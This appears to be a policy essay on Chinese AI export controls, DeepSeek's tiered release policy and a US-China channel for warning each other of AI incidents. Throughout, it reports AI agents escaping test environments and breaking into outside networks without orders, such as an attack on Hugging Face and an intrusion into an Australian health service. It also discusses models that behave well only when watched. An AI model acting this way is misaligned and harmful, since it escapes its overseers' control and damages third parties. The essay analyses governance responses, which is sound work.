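The spokesperson gave safety as the first reason for the AI controls. The spokesperson said criminals or other hostile groups could use the listed technologies to attack critical infrastructure, and that China wanted AI to remain under human control at all times. In a longer version of the interview, published in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the spokesperson said the ministries wanted to prevent technology from getting out of control and spreading improperly, and that they had listened to the main companies beforehand.

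The ban on exporting AI-driven malware fits this explanation well. Other items have more to do with secrecy, since a model trained on sensitive data might reveal that data, and a foreign army could study an agent built for Chinese defence. Trade explains much of the rest, as the same draft covers methods of making solar panels and gene therapies. Analysts quoted by Global Times said that China needed to keep core technologies from leaving the country now that it exports them as well as importing them.

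The exemptions suggest that Beijing was also careful not to hurt its AI companies. Foreigners can still use a restricted model through a website, and could misuse it, but the developer keeps the weights and can block their accounts. The distinction makes sense for safety, and it also lets companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep selling to foreign customers.

Foreign observers disagreed about what the draft means for open models. CNAS suggested that it signalled a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights, while Concordia AI wrote in its headline that the controls were "not the end of open weight". The automatic licence for open-source releases supports Concordia's view, as long as officials do grant it automatically. But a developer would have to apply before publishing a restricted model, and the government could later make the licence harder to get. The exemption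 for published technology also gives companies a reason to publish a technology before the ministries add it to the list.

### What an AI law could add

A general AI law could cover what the export controls do not, including a model that never leaves its developer's computers in China. Concordia AI's newsletter reported on new expert drafts of such a law in October 2026. Such drafts do not bind the legislature. Cheung and Wang note that the legislature did not commission even the best-known draft, the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, whose full title has always included the words "expert draft for suggestions".

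How the final law affected non-public models would depend largely on whether it required a licence to provide, develop or use a high-risk model. If it required a licence to provide one, a company could build the model and use it internally for years without applying. If it required a licence to develop one, the company would have to apply before training began, when neither it nor the regulator could be sure what the model would be able to do. If it required a licence to use one, the company could finish and test the model but would need permission before its engineers relied on it.

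A research exemption could make any of these rules ineffective. Universities need one, because a student who trains a small model shouldn't have to wait for a licence. But an AI company can describe nearly everything it does as research, including using an agent to write the code for its next commercial product.

### What the developers have promised

Without such a law, much depends on what developers choose to do. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Such commitments can create shared expectations, but each developer still needs its own people and procedures to decide whether to switch on a particular model.

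Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had set up a new safety department. Such a department could matter more at ByteDance than at some other Chinese developers, because ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Outside researchers can question Doubao through ByteDance's services, but they can't download and examine the weights. The department's influence will depend on whether it can delay a product that the rest of the company wants to launch.

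DeepSeek publishes its weights, but it used to say little about its safety tests. In 2025, Chang and Hsiao relayed a newspaper report that the company had quietly tested its models for frontier risks (*DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*). DeepSeek did not publish the results. It has since commissioned Concordia AI to assess a version of its V4 Pro model, and Concordia published the assessment on 25 November 2026.

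On 3 December, DeepSeek released a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risks". It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng, 2026), DeepSeek asks what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. The second question is worth asking separately because a model that can deceive people may seldom try to.

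In each of the four areas, DeepSeek places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 on a test of hacking ability, and the frontier models DeepSeek uses for comparison score 80. The scores in the table are invented, but the requirements come from Cheng and from Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

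| New model's score | Tier | Before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
|---:|---|---|
| 45 | L1 | The model must pass the applicable safety assessment |
| 65 | L2 | DeepSeek must also compare the risk with a red line, apply strict safeguards, test the model without guardrails, and get its ethics committee's approval |
| 85 | L3 | DeepSeek must show, in internal records, that the remaining risk is safely below the red line, and get the committee's approval |

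Testing without guardrails is one of the best features of DeepSeek's policy. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that every model DeepSeek plans to open-source must be tested this way. DeepSeek can add filters that block dangerous requests when it runs a model on its own website, but those filters do not come with the weights, so a test that included them would make the open model look safer than it is.

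A model's tier depends on what competitors have published. If another company published a model that scored 70, DeepSeek's model with a score of 65 would fall from L2 to L1, although its abilities had not changed. This makes sense because criminals could already download the stronger model and would gain little from DeepSeek's. But if every developer followed the same rule, each release would make the next one easier to approve, and risk could rise gradually across the industry. DeepSeek partly allows for this by estimating a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one. The red line should also limit the increase if it stays fixed, but models in L1 do not have to go through the red-line analysis.

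The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and from teams including safety, legal affairs and product, and it may invite outside experts. Liu Xiaojie doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit, and a committee of employees would find that conflict especially hard to handle. DeepSeek also keeps the safety margin for an L3 model in internal records, though it promises to publish a summary of its test results and its reasons with each model.

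### Before release, or before use?

DeepSeek's policy applies to models released as published weights or as a service through a website or API, although DeepSeek describes it as covering a model's whole life cycle. DeepSeek assigns a tier to each "candidate release", so assessments are due before release. The published tiers do not require an assessment before DeepSeek's own engineers start using a model.

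Some of the other measures help before a model is released. DeepSeek says it screens its training data and protects its models against theft and unauthorised access, which matters as much for an unreleased model as for a public one. The ethics committee could also examine internal projects, as MIIT's rules on ethics review may already require.

If a model's remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing the ability from every copy would protect DeepSeek's own network as well as the public, but choosing another version would leave the dangerous one on the company's computers, where engineers might still find it useful.

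Two American developers had recently acted at an earlier stage, on models that the public could not yet use. Liu Xiaojie reports that OpenAI paused the training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the first phase of training its next model from November to January. DeepSeek could do the same under its own authority, but its policy mainly sets conditions for releasing a model.

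### The cost of holding a model back

A closed model can still be public. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max but sold access to the model. A company that offers such access to the Chinese public usually has to file the model with CAC, but a company that lets only its own staff use the model does not. The table compares a company's options for a model that is very good at hacking.

| Developer's choice | Who could misuse the model | Who can test it |
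|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Offer it as a public service in China | Customers who get past the filters | Customers and the regulator |
| Keep it inside the company | Staff, or someone who steals the weights | The company and anyone it invites |

With each row down the table, fewer people can misuse the model, but fewer can discover that something is wrong with it. The risk that the model acts by itself does not shrink in the same way, and may even grow, because a developer can give its own agent more computing power and wider access than any customer would get. The prototype behind much of the attack on Hugging Face was in the last row.

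The roundtable's proposals would move the most dangerous models down the table, and so would DeepSeek's L3 tier if the company also decided not to offer a risky model as a service. Either could be the right decision about release but leave the regulator knowing less. If a developer concluded that its new model was too dangerous for anyone else to use, the government would have a strong reason to know about it, but the Interim Measures would not require the developer to file anything.

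Developers already decide whether each model is safe enough to release. Requiring them to tell a regulator when they decide a model is not safe enough would be a small change that could reduce this problem. The notice could be confidential, and would need to explain only what danger the company had found, who could still use the model and how the company was containing the danger. A company might avoid the duty by never formally proposing a release. A rule that applied as soon as a company used a model internally would be harder to avoid, but it would also cover many more harmless models.

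### Should China keep publishing its best models?

Publishing a model's weights avoids the secrecy, and Beijing has other reasons to favor it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of the computing power of the United States, which he thought put it two years behind. Open release lets programmers around the world improve a Chinese model without using Chinese computers. It also helps Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their products to a model once they have its weights.

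Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, and that developers had made more than 200,000 new models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Openness can also overcome distrust of Chinese companies. A product director at Z.ai said that Americans "just don't accept your API", but they may use a model they can run on their own machines.

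Chinese experts also make a security argument for open weights. At the May roundtable, Gu Lingyun of Peking University described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. A ministry or bank that has the weights can run the model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut off its access. DeepSeek says open release also lets outsiders check how a model behaves and helps defenders adapt it to their needs.

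Gu also recognised the main objection, that nobody can recall weights after publication. Users can alter the model and pass it on, and neither the developer nor the regulator can track the copies. The 2025 version of TC260's framework warned that open models could help criminals train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment called this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, but found the proposed technical remedies unsatisfying.

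American government tests suggest that criminals might not even need to alter a Chinese model to misuse it. According to Just Security, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Better refusals would help on DeepSeek's website but would do less for the open version, because a skilled user can train a model to stop refusing. Ensuring that an open-weight model lacks the dangerous ability is a more reliable protection.

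An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing today's largest models changes little. The engineer argued that most people do not have the computers to run them on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which does, already has stronger models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), and will not run on a home computer. The argument is reasonable for a foreign government but less convincing for criminals, who can rent computers, may need only a few agents to break into a company, and may not have access to the stronger American models.

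So far the government has sided with the supporters of openness. In his Shanghai speech, Xi encouraged open source while warning about loss of control. Trivium China, in *Regulating open source* (2026), took this to mean that China would not abandon open source. The government's position could change if an open Chinese model caused serious harm inside China, because the sovereignty argument would then count against publication.

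Companies can let outsiders test a model before deciding whether to publish it. The model stays non-public during testing, but the developer is no longer alone in knowing what it can do. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the weights on 27 July. In August the model bypassed a test environment at the British AI Security Institute, but by then anyone could have downloaded a copy. If Moonshot had given the model to independent testers a month or two earlier, it could have used their findings to decide whether to publish. Z.ai tried a staged release with GLM-5.3 in September, and DeepSeek says it will consider one for its L2 models.

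## Talks with the United States and others on preventing AI incidents

An AI agent that escapes from a Chinese laboratory could break into computers abroad as easily as computers in China. Chinese rules might not require the developer to tell anyone about a foreign victim. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a direct line for warning each other about AI incidents, but they have published very little about how it would work.

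### From Geneva to Beijing

The Chinese and American governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese side about American restrictions on technology. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the meeting to "setting up the table" and finds no concrete results in what the two sides published afterwards.

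Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was fairly easy to agree on, because neither government had said it wanted a machine to make that decision. The agreement did not cover what AI companies do in their own laboratories.

The talks restarted when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, announced on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Guo gave no date or agenda. American media had reported three topics for the summit, according to The Wire China: unexpected behaviour of AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by criminals and other non-state groups. Neither government confirmed the list. If it was accurate,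 officials were already planning to discuss something close to loss of control two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

Political conditions for the talks were poor. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on Chinese companies before Trump's visit to Beijing and a memo by his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists considered the promise of the new channels for dialogue uncertain.

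Diplomats and technology officials handled the Geneva talks, but trade negotiators took over most of the work in 2026. Analysts at Fudan University say this was because the trade negotiators already met often and had a stable way of communicating. The analysts expected the change to make the AI talks lean towards trade matters such as export controls. Trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, which could be a problem because a warning about an escaped agent is useful only if neither side withholds it to get something in return.

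### Two accounts of the Washington summit

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade talks, in New York. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that Bessent afterwards said the AI dialogue had been established. Bessent also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the wider trade consultations candid, in-depth and constructive.

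Xi arrived at the White House four days later. He urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The White House then published a fact sheet on what the two governments had agreed, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council issued its own account. The passages on AI in the two accounts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word.

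| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed, on "super intelligence" | Agreed, on AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders chose "super intelligence" | "AI" |

Both governments therefore confirmed the dialogue, the November exchange and the incident channel. The Chinese text does not support the American claim about the name. The difference could matter because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human. Under that definition, the prototype that attacked Hugging Face would not have qualified, and no AI incident so far would have justified a warning. Trump's administration uses the term for AI in general, so the officials who run the channel will probably ignore the problem, but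 a written definition would remove it.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) nevertheless concluded that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement, while noting that American officials had already announced plans for an incident line. This is partly because the article went online a few hours before the White House published its fact sheet, but the conclusion was still reasonable afterwards. Neither government has published a signed text, and the two accounts contain no duties, deadlines or definitions. They commit the governments to talk and to build a channel, and either could abandon the plan without breaking a treaty.

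The governments also had different hopes for the dialogue. China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Kratsios welcomed diplomacy but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance".

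### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the plan in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models "before their release" and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

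Exchanging testing methods would be useful, especially if one side had found a way to catch models that behave well only when watched. But Bessent did not offer to share test results, and he tied the work to a model's release, which would leave out models that developers keep for their own engineers. China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention testing before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), so this part of the agenda may be mainly American.

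Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for the two countries to address AI security risks together, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

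This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. For example, an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in ten minutes is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Governments may also disagree about which cyberattacks are major military operations. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It also would not apply to a civilian company's agent that attacks somebody without orders, as happened in July.

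BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It does not list any guardrails, and the phrase may mean little more than the military understanding and the channel.

Whether the promised November exchange took place depends on whether the leaders' own discussion of AI in Shenzhen counts. Bessent had said in advance that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so both governments could say they had kept their promise. Two days before the meeting, they had still not announced a separate date for the exchange. By early December, no separate session of officials or technical experts had come to light, and no published procedure for the channel had either.

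### What a warning would involve

Suppose the Hangzhou company's unreleased agent, without orders from anyone at the company, gets out of its research cluster and breaks into the network of a hospital in Ohio. It copies files and slows down the computers that schedule operations.

Officials would first have to decide whether the attack on the hospital counts as an incident. In September Bessent spoke of threats to national security, and in November of serious incidents. The attack is serious, but an attack on one hospital may not threaten national security. EconoTimes describes a harder case from June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, some officials would have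 called this a near miss and others an intrusion into a government network.

The two governments could set the threshold by harm, such as deaths, financial loss or damage to a power grid. Such a threshold is fairly easy to agree on, but the warning comes late. They could also set it by behaviour, so that a government sends a warning whenever an agent gets out of its test environment and enters a system in the other country. That would have covered the Australian case. An even lower threshold, at the point where an agent first reaches the internet without permission, would have applied to OpenAI's agents in late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face became public. But it would also produce many alerts about agents that did nothing further, and officials may stop reading them.

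It is also unclear who would send the warning. Bessent spoke of a government reporting incidents involving "its" models, which could mean those of its own agencies or of every company in the country. The second reading makes more sense, because companies own the models that have escaped so far. Neither government has said which office will staff the channel. In China, CAC already receives reports of cyber incidents, but the trade officials who negotiated the channel do not. In the United States, several agencies share responsibility for cyber defence, intelligence and the testing of AI models.

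Bessent wants the warnings to be prompt but has not named a deadline. If the Hangzhou company treated the break-in as reportable under China's domestic rules, Beijing might learn of a very serious case within five hours of the company noticing it. That could be fast enough to help the hospital, but it would be too slow if the agent had entered a military network. An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave a government only minutes to judge the other side's role, according to Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

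Beijing would also need evidence that the intruder was a runaway agent. Without it, the message would sound like an excuse, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same one. Network addresses and times would let the hospital check that Beijing was describing the right intrusion. Records of the agent's instructions could support the claim that nobody had ordered the attack, though a government could forge them. Helping to stop the attack would probably be the most convincing evidence. If the intrusion stopped at the moment the company switched off the agent, the Americans would have some reason to believe the rest of the message, although a spy could also stop on request.

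Finally, the two sides have not agreed on what the recipient may do with a warning. The Americans could use it only to protect the hospital, or they could also publish it, impose sanctions on the company, or study the agent's methods and use them against China. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the countries have no shared criteria for sending a notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A promise not to punish a company because of a warning would encourage Beijing to send one. But it could also protect a careless developer, and the hospital's patients would have good reason to object to that.

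### The precedent of the nuclear centres

Supporters of an AI channel often point to the precedent of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) writes that Trump and Xi could follow this model if they avoid its limitations.

One centre is in Washington and the other in Moscow, and both are open day and night. They are separate from the hotline between the two leaders. Their staff mostly exchange written notices in agreed formats. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each country gives the other at least 24 hours' notice before test-launching a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and expected landing area.

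The arrangement worked well for reasons that have little to do with trust. Both sides knew exactly what to report, and each could check a notice with its own satellites and radar, so it would soon have caught a false one. The staff also had constant practice. The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notices under their last nuclear arms treaty, New START, and a duty officer who handles such messages every day knows what a normal one looks like. Finally, even hostile governments had an interest in not mistaking a missile test for an attack. When Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023, it stopped sending most of the notices but said it would continue to announce missile launches.

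The centres were less useful for cyberattacks. Washington and Moscow agreed in 2013 to use them for cyber incidents too. In October 2016 the American government used the system to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election, and Russia went on denying that it was involved. Both countries can see a missile's bright trail, but they could not agree on who was behind the hacking. An AI incident is much more like the hacking than the missile test, and it may also be unclear whether any person was behind it.

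China has a poor record with direct lines. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. The two countries had agreed on a hotline between their presidents the year before, yet it took about a week for Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin to speak. Chinese leaders were angry, and an early conversation might have looked like acceptance of the American explanation. During a similar delay after an AI incident, the agent could keep running.

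This is a good reason to give the AI channel to technical duty officers instead of leaders. An engineer in Beijing could confirm an address or ask for an agent to be switched off without accepting any account of who was to blame. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel would need designated contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. Kelly and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before the first crisis. The two offices could start with regular test messages and exercises using invented incidents.

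### When the model is secret

The most capable AI models belong to companies, unlike missiles, which belong to governments that know where they are. A government can pass on only what those companies have told it or what it has found out itself. China's filing rules exempt models that only a developer's own staff use. In the United States, the largest developers send their summaries about internal use to California, but the federal government would run the channel.

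The developer may also start investigating later than the victim, as OpenAI did. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have learned about the attack from the victim, and any American warning would have come too late.

A channel could even make such a case more dangerous. Once both governments have promised to report accidents, each may treat the other's silence as a sign that an attack is deliberate. American officials might ask Beijing about the intruder in the Ohio hospital and hear that China knows of no incident. That answer could be honest if the engineers in Hangzhou had not yet noticed the escape, but it would look like a lie to Washington. Both governments therefore need a way to say "we do not know yet" through the channel, and a quick way to ask their own developers.

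Even a government that knew everything about an incident might hesitate to warn others, because a useful warning can reveal a secret. The table shows what Beijing might put in a message about the hospital.

| Information in the warning | How it helps the Americans | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Times and network addresses | They can find and block the agent | Which company or data centre is involved |
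| The software flaw the agent used | They can repair other computers | A flaw that Chinese spies could have used |
| The agent's abilities | They can judge how far it may spread | That China has a strong unreleased model |
| Full records of the agent's work | They can check whether it acted alone | How the company trains and tests its models |

The information in the first row is the most urgent and reveals the least, so a government could send it at once and decide about the other rows later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also quotes, suggests that cooperation could start with limited technical information, without revealing sensitive details. This would be useful during an incident but less useful for preventing the next one, because the recipient would not learn that a new kind of model can get through a barrier that used to work.

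The software flaw is the hardest item to decide on. If the agent had found an unknown weakness in a program that hospitals in both countries use, each day the flaw stayed secret would leave Chinese hospitals exposed too. An intelligence service might still want to keep the flaw secret for its own use, and the AI company would probably not have the final say.

Companies have their own reasons to keep quiet about incidents. In September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, Lim and Kok report. If a warning named one of these firms, Washington could use it against the firm. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies were missing from the plan. One remedy would be to let developers contact a foreign victim directly, as any company can when it discovers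 its computers are attacking somebody. The governments would then use their channel mainly to confirm that the attack was not an act of state.

### Scientists and unofficial talks

Much of the preparatory work has taken place outside government, where former officials and scientists can test an idea without committing their countries to it. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025) describes a meeting in Dubai in November 2025, where more than 30 participants, including former senior Pentagon official Colin Kahl, discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers. They also worked through specific scenarios to better understand what each side means by "loss of control". An incident channel will need a shared vocabulary like this, because two duty officers cannot classify an event if they use the same words for different things.

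In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts made more specific proposals. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists a ban on AI interference with nuclear systems, human control over consequential cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. Nine days after Reuters reported the proposals, the governments announced something closely resembling the hotline, although American officials were probably already working on it. Chinese government agencies also took part in a dialogue with American participants in Beijing on 25 August, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Such meetings are called "Track 1.5" because they mix officials with outsiders.

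The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists, including Andrew Yao and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called on developers to assess models before deployment and to inform at least their own government when a model passed a dangerous threshold. The scientists can't compel companies to do either, but informing governments would greatly help an incident channel, because officials would already know which companies had models capable of causing an international incident.

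The Singapore Consensus covers AI safety research. Scientists from China, the United States and other countries drew up the first edition in 2025, and another followed in 2026. The 2025 text divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use. Its premise is that competitors can share some of this work because all of them would benefit. For instance, a better method of detecting that an agent has left its test environment would help laboratories in both Hangzhou and San Francisco without making their models more capable.

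### The United Nations and China's new organisation

A channel between Washington and Beijing would do nothing for other countries affected by AI incidents, because they would not be part of it. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government service and took over a German programmers' website, and Kimi K3 got around a British test environment.

China prefers to work through a wider organisation, and in July 2025 it proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. The organisation could help poorer countries that lack their own AI testing institutes. It is less likely to handle sensitive warnings about American models, because Washington distrusts international AI bodies and would be especially wary of one that China sponsors.

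A committee of the World Internet Conference instead centres its proposals on the United Nations. The UN has the advantage that nearly every country belongs to it, and in 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue. These bodies can gather evidence and help governments agree on terms, but they are too slow to respond to an agent that is already in a hospital's computer systems. The conference's connection to CAC may also make other governments wary. Kratsios has rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control", so the present American administration is unlikely to accept binding UN rules.

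A more modest arrangement could connect the two approaches. If China and the United States agreed on a form for reporting incidents, other governments could adopt it and add their own contact points. The UN would not have to run the system or see the messages.

### Competition and common interests

Export controls are the most persistent obstacle. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those in data centres abroad. Bessent, the treasury secretary, defended the limits and said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between this and the military understanding. A Chinese official may find that hard to accept when Bessent asks how China tests its models.

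China called the accusations of copying "groundless", while the American agencies said the copying was likely done with "Chinese government awareness". If the agencies believe that, they will be reluctant to share detailed test methods, which could show a competitor which abilities American laboratories consider most advanced. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. He still considered the New York meeting a success because both sides had agreed to keep talking, and he thought they could discuss copying once they had built some trust.

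Sun thinks the two countries can set up the channel before they trust each other, because they only have to recognise that they are vulnerable. Harjani agrees that it is easily achievable but doubts that they will use it effectively, and he expects companies to compete as hard as before. Chan also warns that distrust could hold up progress. These views are compatible if one separates the two parts of the plan. A list of contacts and a form for urgent warnings require very little trust, as the missile notices showed, while an exchange about how to test the strongest models requires much more.

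There is some agreement about the underlying problem. NCUSCR (2026), an American organisation that promotes relations with China, published the conclusions of an unofficial dialogue on the digital economy from October 2025. The participants saw AI as a core source of future competitiveness, but agreed that it posed systemic risks that "no single country can address alone". The escapes of 2026 have since given both governments a practical reason to act. The United States has an interest in making sure that China does not mistake an American company's accident for an American attack, and China has the same interest when the accident is at a Chinese company.

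The benefits would be uneven at first. The known escapes have mostly involved American models, so most of the early warnings would probably go from Washington to Beijing. China would have little to send back, because its rules would give the government little information about unreleased Chinese models. Some American officials could reasonably object that this is a bad deal. Beijing could address that objection by requiring its largest developers to report any escape to the government, even when the model is not public and the victim is abroad.

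Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will probably spend much of their time on tariffs, but they could name the offices that will run the channel and set a date for its first test message without settling any of their disputes over chips or copying.
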